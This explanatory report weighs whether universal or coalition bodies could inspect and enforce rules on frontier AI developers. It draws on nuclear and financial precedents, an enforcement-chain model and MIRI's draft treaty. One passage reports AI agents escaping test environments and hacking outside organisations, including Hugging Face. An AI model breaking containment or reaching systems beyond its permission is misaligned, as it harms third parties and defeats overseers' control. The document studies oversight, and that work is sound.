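# Can joint international bodies credibly inspect and enforce rules on AI developers?

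## What a joint enforcer is and what makes one credible

A joint enforcer is a body through which several states inspect AI developers or enforce rules on them. The idea comes from older bodies that check nuclear plants, chemical factories and banks. No worldwide joint enforcer exists for AI. The European Union comes closest, because it enforces its AI Act on behalf of 27 states, though only against companies that do business in its market.

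Such a body would watch the frontier developers, the companies and state laboratories that build the most capable general AI models. There are few of them, mostly in the United States and China, because few organizations can assemble the computing power. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. The risks extend beyond the countries where the models are built. For example, a model could help an attacker break into hospital computers in a country that had no part in building it and no say over its release. The home state, the state in whose territory and under whose law a developer operates, has that say.

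In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take offline, for everyone, the most capable model made by Anthropic, an American developer. Two weeks later it restored access for roughly a hundred American institutions. European officials publicly complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, recounts the episode and notes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States test new models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance.

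By the autumn, 22 leaders and ministers, none of them American or Chinese, had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee incident reports and containment standards, which keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. The safety accord that leading companies had signed at the White House a month earlier was voluntary and had no formal enforcement mechanism, as the news agency Report noted in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

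### What inspectors could check

Developers train a model by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Chips are physical and can be counted, so computing power is the easiest part of the business to inspect. Many proposals therefore place a model under oversight once its training uses more than a set number of arithmetical operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms make it possible to get the same ability from less computation.

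Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspections could work. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip could leave unnoticed. The operator would keep a register of the jobs the chips ran. Inspectors would check the register by re-running a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, then add up the hours left unaccounted for.

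Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm that 6.9 million of those hours went to permitted work. If a forbidden training run would need 5 million, the remaining 300,000 hours are too few to hide the whole run, but they could hide part of it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state might spread a run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a clean result at one data centre means little unless inspectors also know that no data centre is missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on confirming the declared uses of chips and then ruling out undeclared ones.

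Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so inspectors would also want to see safety tests, for instance of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. They would have to establish that the developer tested the same model it released, and run the test without either side stealing the model or the test questions. Someone would then have to interpret the result. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's testing institute, which holds that such tests cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's point that a model that does badly on a test of some dangerous ability is probably harmless in that respect, but a model that does well may be harmless too, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur build a bioweapon.

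Security and incidents are more familiar subjects for inspection. Inspectors can examine how well a company guards its models against theft, and can check its incident reports against its records and what its staff tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to the inner workings of models, details of training, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with employees. It grades audits on four levels. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, and a rival government would presumably want the highest.

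Baker and colleagues list six sources of assurance: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The ones that rely on people could begin with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the ones that rely on hardware until engineers have done much more work. The UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If they are right, a joint enforcer founded in the next few years would depend mainly on in-person inspections, and on governments allowing them.

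### How international bodies work

An international inspectorate usually has a permanent staff, called the secretariat, which includes the inspectors. A governing board of member governments oversees the secretariat and votes on what it reports. The full membership meets less often, to approve budgets and elect the board.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957, is the model most people have in mind for a joint enforcer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. The agency uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check whether nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Under its statute, the director general answers to the Board of Governors, but the director general and staff may not take instructions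 from anyone outside the agency or disclose industrial secrets they come across.

Each government on the board has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, but governments don't have an equal chance of getting a seat. The outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among them, and the general conference elects the rest. The same rule for AI would in effect give the United States and China permanent seats and let them vote on reports about their own developers.

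When IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the 35-member board. If the board determines that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The word "shall" governs each of these steps, so the procedure is automatic in theory, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. In practice, the board votes. On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Governments, which have allies and trading partners to consider, therefore decide what the facts established by inspectors amount to.

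### Rules on states and rules on companies

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards, and each government must then police the reactors and firms in its territory. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to then, all by states.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, regulates the users of nuclear material directly, as well as states. Its current regulation, in force since July 2025, requires those users to declare information to the European Commission and keep operating records (European Commission, 2025). Euratom inspectors compare an operator's books with the physical stock. While Britain was a member, they sometimes did this there alongside IAEA inspectors, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet*.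 The Commission can send inspectors into member states, start legal proceedings against a state and impose sanctions on an operator. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* credits this combination of powers for the fact that nobody has detected a major diversion of material since 1958. This is some evidence that the powers work, though Euratom's members are close partners, and the record would not include a diversion that nobody detected.

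Whether the rules bind states or companies matters a good deal for AI, because most frontier developers are private companies. If the rules bind states, inspectors have to work through the company's home state, which can help them, stall them or shield a firm it regards as a national asset. The state may well be tempted to protect the firm. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that legislators in Washington and the government in Beijing were both backing off stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. If the rules bind companies, inspectors can deal directly with a company that breaks them. But states must first grant them that power, and a company under investigation can still ask its government for protection.

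### Credible to whom?

A joint enforcer is credible if potential rule-breakers expect it to catch and punish them, and if other states believe it reports truthfully.

A developer tempted to cheat weighs what it would gain against the chance of being punished. It therefore cares about whether the inspectors are effective, and not much about whether they are fair.

A state that accepts limits on AI development wants to know that its rivals are not secretly breaking them. Baker and colleagues treat this need for assurance as the root of the problem, since a state that holds back alone may end up at a strategic disadvantage. The state will discount the findings of any inspector whom a rival could fool or pressure. It will also worry that inspectors who visit its own laboratories will learn its secrets.

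The public, and the many states with no frontier developer of their own, can rarely examine the evidence, so they judge by what they can see, such as who voted and whether the powerful had to obey the same rules. Fred Iklé, an American strategist writing in 1961 about a ban on nuclear tests, argued that evidence of a violation must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", because governments need public support to keep up a punishment. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) found that many allies stopped trusting American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove its charge that the Soviet Union was using chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some of them may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

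An enforcer can be credible to one audience but not another. When Washington ordered Anthropic's model offline, the developer complied, but Europeans felt more dependent than before. By contrast, the UN's scientific panel on AI represents a worldwide membership, but developers have no reason to fear it because the UN has no presence where companies build models. The Iran resolution divided governments. Twenty-three supported it, Russia, China and Niger voted against it, and Iran's mission dismissed it as "political" (The Express Tribune, 2026).

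More inspection does not always make a joint enforcer more credible to everyone. When inspectors see more confidential material, a rival government can put more weight on their conclusions, but the inspectors can publish a smaller share of the evidence for others.

### The enforcement chain

For a breach to end in punishment, four things must happen in turn. Inspectors get access, they reach a finding, the governing board decides that someone broke a rule, and somebody carries out the penalty. This is the enforcement chain, and a developer weighing a breach can put it as a sum:

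expected penalty = P(access) × P(finding, given access) × P(decision, given finding) × P(penalty, given decision) × size of penalty

Each P is a probability between 0 and 1, and each assumes that the step before it succeeded. In an invented example, inspectors have an 80% chance of getting in and, once in, a 70% chance of finding the breach. The board then has a 50% chance of agreeing that it was a breach, and members have a 50% chance of carrying out the penalty. The chance that a breach is punished is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14. About six breaches in seven go unpunished, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. A $2 billion fine then has an expected cost of $280 million, so it deters only breaches worth less than that.

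The obvious remedy is a bigger fine. The table compares it with repairs to the weakest links, again with invented figures.

| Change | Chance that a breach ends in a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None: $2 billion fine | 14% | $280 million |
| Fine doubled to $4 billion | 14% | $560 million |
| Decision raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | 22% | $448 million |
| Decision and penalty both raised to 0.8 | 36% | $717 million |
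| Fine doubled, but decision falls to 0.3 and penalty to 0.4 | 7% | $269 million |

If governments were just as willing to impose the larger fine, doubling it would raise the expected penalty more than a good repair to one weak link, and only a repair that turned a 50% chance into a certainty would match it. But governments that hesitate to impose $2 billion on a friendly state's leading company will probably hesitate longer over $4 billion, and the last row shows that a modest drop in willingness wipes out the whole gain. If any link is at zero, for example because a powerful member can always block the decision, no fine will deter anyone. For a given improvement in percentage points, strengthening the weakest link always raises the expected penalty most. Adding ten points to a 0.5 link raises it by 20%, compared with 12.5% for a 0.8 link.

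Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. In the article that Roberts revisits, he added that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A violator discourages the reaction mostly by targeting the board's decision, circumvents it by targeting the later links of the chain, and can absorb a penalty that is too small. Iklé also saw that restoring the previous situation is not enough. A penalty that only cancels the gain leaves the violator no worse off when caught and better off when not. If the chance of a penalty is 14%, the penalty must be about seven times the gain to cancel the expected benefit of cheating.

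The decision link may be weak in practice. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. States tend to do little to punish breaches that do not threaten them.

The rival state, by contrast, cares most about the first two links in the chain, because they determine whether a breach comes to light. In the example, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its competitor is cheating, and suppose the inspectors never raise false alarms. If they report nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 16%. That is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps not enough to stake national security on. Larger fines would reassure the rival only indirectly, by making the competitor less likely to cheat.

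The calculation leaves out several factors. A public finding can drive away a company's customers and staff even if the board never acts, so the deterrent may be stronger than the calculation suggests. The access link may also be stronger than it looks. Baker and colleagues note that a regime can presume guilt when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors' rules have done. But urgency weakens the deterrent, because a developer in a close race may gladly accept a fine in three years for a six-month lead now. A fine also can't undo some harms, such as the theft of a model or a disaster caused by one. To prevent those, an enforcer would need the power to halt the work beforehand.

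### Where the positions divide

People who want frontier AI developers held to rules disagree about who should enforce them. Some want a body open to every state, usually under the United Nations, arguing that everyone bears the risk. Others want a coalition of states that choose one another and can put pressure on outsiders. Hatz describes one such plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Hatz also notes the recurring objection that a coalition of advanced states may deepen global inequality.

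The remaining option is to leave enforcement to national governments. Scher and Thiergart, who mostly write about treaties, concede that domestic law could control frontier AI by itself, at least for a time, if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and guards its models well.

Much of the disagreement is about how governments behave. Would the United States or China let foreign inspectors into its leading companies? Can governments with opposed interests agree that a developer broke a rule, and will they then impose a penalty that hurts them too? Defenders of a universal body need more of these answers to be yes than anyone else does. Defenders of a coalition hope that control of chips and markets can compensate when some of the answers are no, but they have to explain what states outside the coalition will do. The three camps also disagree about whether overseers who have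 broken rules themselves can still expect others to obey.

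## The case for one body open to all states

In September 2026, heads of government took up the idea of a universal body, which had been discussed in research papers. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders by text message, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes. On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations in New York. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

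### What the leaders asked for

The Call asks companies to develop open safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

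The Call's wording is cautious. "Explore" commits nobody to anything, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and names no thresholds. In the enforcement chain, verification would cover access and findings, and a meeting of states would give governments an occasion to make decisions, but the text includes no penalties. It also directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, which can't make a test mandatory for themselves, and leaves unclear whether national governments or the new institution would require it.

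News reports disagreed about how many had signed the Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and its prime minister both signed. The 20 countries are about a tenth of the UN's members, but they are varied and include Germany, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the launch list. The Jakarta Post (2026), in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, noted that Japan and India are also absent. The Call remains open to other leaders.

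The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call the same day and urged member states to explore the institution it describes. He also encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had just released a brief on the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The member states would have to create the body and pay for it, because a secretary-general can only urge them to do so.

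The roughly 400 scientists who wrote in October asked for something narrower, a body to oversee incident reports and containment standards. Containment had failed publicly that year. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. A shared registry of such incidents would require much less of a home state than inspections, since companies could file the reports themselves. But it would contain only what companies noticed and chose to report, unless somebody had the power to check their reporting.

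That autumn, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

### The argument

The case starts from the claim that the risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as a reason for signing: "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". After 2026 this is hard to dispute. The Chinese developer Tencent has reported similar behaviour by its agents, so the break-ins were not confined to one company or one country's industry, and the targets have included governments. Even a good national regulator can supervise only the developers within its reach.

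But a coalition of friendly states is also international cooperation, so the premise doesn't yet favour a universal body. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition is not enough, because verification requires inspectors to see where the risks are, which may not be where political trust already exists. Allies who inspect one another learn mostly about laboratories they already trusted. The paper adds that the nuclear age produced institutions as well as alliances, and that the architects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards designed them "for rivals as well as friends".

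The next problem is assurance, since no government will limit its own developers on a rival's word alone. When the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, for example, they agreed on a hotline for warning each other of high-risk incidents, but on little else about AI. The hotline may be useful after an accident, but each side chooses what to disclose over it, so neither can use it to find out what the other is training.

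A neutral secretariat could fill that gap. Inspectors as independent as the IAEA's, and as strictly bound to secrecy, could in principle tell Beijing that a laboratory in California had stayed within its limits without revealing how the laboratory's model works. This requires something that inspectors can check, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of developing and releasing frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Staffing the secretariat may be difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies it would have to inspect. Guterres's invitation to those companies suggests that the UN is already short of such expertise.

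Wide membership is supposed to make a body's findings harder to reject. If a group of American allies accused a Chinese laboratory of cheating, Beijing would call the accusation partisan, and many governments would agree. Rejecting the same finding would be more awkward if it came from a body to which China belonged, and if Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan had voted for it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a version of this argument to the General Assembly. He said that the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership, and that the world should consider a framework convention on AI like the one it has for climate change. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the global commons are best protected by "collective action, agreed through an inclusive process".

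The Toda Peace Institute bases its case on legitimacy, arguing that those who must comply with the rules should have had some part in shaping them. That seems right, but it doesn't stop a government from rejecting a finding it dislikes, as Iran did when it dismissed the IAEA board's vote as political. A government has more to lose by doing so when the body's membership is wide.

States with no frontier developer also need a reason to join, beyond a say in the rules. The IAEA's founders offered countries a bargain in which the agency would help them use nuclear technology for medicine and power, and check that they did not turn it into weapons. The Call suggests a similar bargain when it asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but it does not say who would provide the benefits. Advanced nuclear states had reactors and fuel to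 share, whereas most AI assets are privately owned.

### Can a weak inspectorate grow strong?

Defenders of a universal body usually concede that it would start out weak. They reply that the IAEA did too.

The agency's first safeguards rules, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors, and inspectors could visit only the plants and materials that a state had agreed to place under safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, extended safeguards to all nuclear material in every member state without nuclear weapons. Even then, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state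 gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared material.

So the premise is true of the IAEA. Its critics answer that the agency failed anyway, since it missed Iraq's programme and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The inspectors did miss Iraq's programme, and governments then gave them better tools. In North Korea the inspectors did their job, but governments failed to stop the programme. The inspectors' measurements in 1992 did not match the country's declaration about its plutonium, and the agency's board reported this to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea tested its first bomb 13 years later.

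This is a fair defence of the inspectors but a poor one of the system. It may reassure a rival state that breaches will be detected, but a developer who expects no penalty has as much to gain from cheating as one who expects inspectors to find nothing.

It is much less certain that an AI inspectorate would grow in the same way. The IAEA took 40 years to get from its founding to the Additional Protocol, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The IAEA's biggest step also followed its failure in Iraq. The world had time to learn from that failure because Iraq had not finished a bomb, but there is no guarantee that the first serious failure of AI oversight will leave time to correct it.

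It matters even more which countries were being inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from its safeguards requirement. The United States and the Soviet Union could support stricter inspections partly because these applied mainly to other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the leading countries, because that is where the frontier models are. The IAEA's growth is therefore weak evidence that Washington or Beijing would accept being inspected.

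Not all such regimes grow stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. States negotiated for years over an agreement that would have created inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Biology may be closer to AI than nuclear technology is in some respects, because the work goes on in many private laboratories and the same research can be used for good or harm. The IAEA shows that a weak inspectorate can become a fairly strong one, but one success is not enough to judge how often that happens.

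### Certifying states instead of inspecting companies

One proposal gets around the question of access by sending no inspectors at all. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a body that judges whether governments regulate their developers properly. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, models it on the organisations that set rules for aviation, shipping and banking. It would work like this:

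1. Governments found the body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers.
2. The members agree on safety standards. A standard might forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation of developers, or allow AI systems to build their own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process.
3. Each state writes the standards into its own law and polices the companies in its territory.
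4. The body compares each state's rules with the standards, certifies the states that meet them and publicly flags those that do not.
5. Members trade AI technology only with states that qualify. They can refuse AI services whose supply chains run through a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

The proposal's biggest advantage over an inspectorate is at the fourth step, because laws are public. Trager observes that the body could learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American statutes and executive orders, without sending anyone to California.

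The model for the last step is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It assesses countries, rather than inspecting banks, and lists the ones that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky or stop doing it. The task force began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can also move fast, and adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is probably a more encouraging precedent than the IAEA's 40 years.

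Suppose the body refuses to certify a country that hosts large data centres because the country has no law on reporting incidents. The Netherlands could then withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory. Customers in member states would have to stop buying services that run through those data centres. A developer there would suffer even if its safety record were excellent. That is unfair, but it gives the developer a reason to lobby its government for the missing law. Under an inspectorate, the same developer might have asked its government for protection from the inspectors.

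Certifying a country's laws does not prove that its companies obey them. Beijing could learn from certification that American companies must report incidents, but not whether a particular company had reported all of them. Trager would fill this gap with data from the firms that supply developers with computing power, and with agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Some of the big suppliers develop frontier models themselves, so part of the evidence would come from the companies under suspicion. The scheme would therefore do more for the many states that want decent rules everywhere than for a rival worried about secret training runs. It also leaves the hardest decision unresolved, because somebody would still have to vote that the United States or China had failed, and the members would then have to give up that country's AI products.

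This may not be a universal body in the full sense. Any state could earn a certificate, whatever its political alignment, but the pressure to comply comes from refusing to trade, which advocates of a coalition also hope to use.

### If Washington stays out

Neither of the governments hosting most frontier developers signed the Call, which is the most awkward fact for supporters of a universal body. The American refusal is explicit. President Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that talks on AI must not drift toward global governance. Trump gave his reason after meeting Xi Jinping: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

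That remark bears on the central assumption behind the case for a neutral secretariat, which is that each side wants assurance about the other badly enough to accept inspections of its own laboratories. A government that believes it is far ahead may think it has more to lose from inspections than to learn from them. If the United States stayed out, the Toda Peace Institute's objection to coalitions would also apply to a universal body, because the body could not inspect the American laboratories where much of the risk lies.

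China's position is friendlier, at least in public. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", and attacked the "exclusive small circles" he saw in Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China. Yet China did not sign the Call either. As long as the United States is opposed, China can support a global framework without having to decide whether to let inspectors into its laboratories. A framework that requires consensus would also presumably let China block whatever it disliked.

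The signatories want to begin anyway. Støre told the *Wall Street Journal* that some leaders "step forward" and ask where they can take responsibility, and Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. Trager currently sees little hope of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development. But he thinks both would probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners had joined, and that governments could set one up within months.

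Support has widened somewhat since the Call's launch. On 9 November, nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris that cites the Call. None of those three was on the launch list. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the US government did not. The companies promised to keep the means to shut their models down, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. But the declaration is weaker than the Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) leaves oversight to "competent national authorities". The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they would build on existing arrangements, and they leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company's signature is also limited by its government's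 power over it, as when the US government ordered Anthropic's best model offline in June.

The IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force are of limited help as precedents here, because neither shows how a body founded without the United States could later bring it in. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA, and American leaders backed the Task Force from the start. Trager's answer is trade, and he names five economies whose exports the chip industry would struggle to replace: the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call and Japan signed the Paris declaration, but South Korea and Taiwan appear on neither list.

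## The case for a smaller coalition that controls chips and markets

Refusing to sell chips can work even without wide agreement among governments. Advocates of a smaller coalition therefore propose that a few states set strict rules for their own developers, then use their hold on chips, cloud computing and markets to bring in everyone else.

A handful of governments acting together could decide who gets new AI chips, because the supply depends on a few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes this supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC probably makes most of them in just two or three plants. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory.

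A small group can also agree on stricter rules. Suppose five governments would accept permanent inspectors in their data centres, forty would accept a yearly visit, and the rest would only send a written report. An agreement that needs everyone's consent could require only the written report. The five could agree to permanent inspectors among themselves, and each would have to trust only four other governments with what the inspectors learn.

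A coalition of chip producers can also withhold hardware that states outside it would struggle to replace, whereas a state that ignores a UN body may lose very little.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed plan for a coalition, a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI is an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

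The main limits apply to training runs, which the draft measures in arithmetic operations. The times below are the draft's estimates for H100s, an Nvidia chip it uses as a yardstick.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
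| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years | More than 28 hours |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for oversight. Companies had trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's limit by the middle of 2025, so the treaty would halt frontier development rather than supervise it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They would also ban research that makes general models more capable or much cheaper to train. Few people who want inspections would go that far, but a coalition with milder limits could use many of the same methods of inspection and enforcement.

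Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities they had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Each member would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the secretariat's director general and decide by consensus, so each country would have a veto. The secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips and check how operators used them. In an emergency, the director general could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries in the coalition could suggest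 amendments, and the council could invite some of them to its debates. They would have no vote, but any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would bind them.

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities and would use much the same methods that Scher and Thiergart described, such as cameras and re-running sample jobs. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A training run in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so inspectors from either country could stop a run in the other.

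The draft provides challenge inspections for suspected undeclared sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both it and the accuser had approved, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, even when the site is on a council member's own territory, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of a secret data centre at home. This puts the decision link in the enforcement chain at or near zero for the two states that host most frontier developers.

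The proposal partly makes up for this by letting the two governments check on each other directly. The secretariat would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, to use alongside their own intelligence. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

A member that suspects a breach would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. If that failed, the council could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. Any member with credible evidence could also take what the draft calls protective actions without waiting for the council. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The member would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the others would agree not to treat a proportionate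 response as aggression. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus.

Between the two leading powers, the final penalty is a threat to sabotage or bomb each other's data centres. Either could make that threat without a treaty, and carrying it out against a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous. The draft is more convincing as a way to assure each government that the other is complying. American and Chinese officials would inspect each other's facilities, so neither government would have to rely on a secretariat it might not trust, but other countries would have to take the two governments' word.

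Members would need the secretariat's permission to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and the secretariat would normally refuse. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member states, but they would be subject to protective actions even though they had not signed the agreement. A member could leave after twelve months' notice if it first gave up its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

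Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. The hotline that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in September 2026 resembles a measure from their second stage, which also includes advance notice of major training runs.

### Would it work without the whole world?

According to a 2025 estimate, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A coalition therefore has to restrain outsiders as well as its own members.

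In an essay, MIRI argues that a smaller coalition could enforce rules on AI developers without worldwide adoption. Outsiders would lack the chips for large training runs, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Inspectors would monitor the coalition's chips, so outsiders could not use them remotely. Members would forbid their citizens and companies from helping banned projects abroad. To encourage states to join, the coalition would offer access to shared computing power and help with costs. It would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out, and sabotage those that raced to build superintelligence.

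Much of this is plausible when the coalition includes China. According to the essay, the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and no outside country seems able to prove this wrong soon. The claim is much weaker for a coalition of democracies, since China already makes AI chips and is trying to copy the rest of the supply chain.

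Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. The draft estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China. A thousand of those, 1% of the lower figure, could reach the treaty's ban threshold in about twelve days. Recent American controls have had gaps too. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says export controls on China need to be restored as well as strengthened. Wiblin also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American companies, which would let it get finished models without the chips needed to train them.

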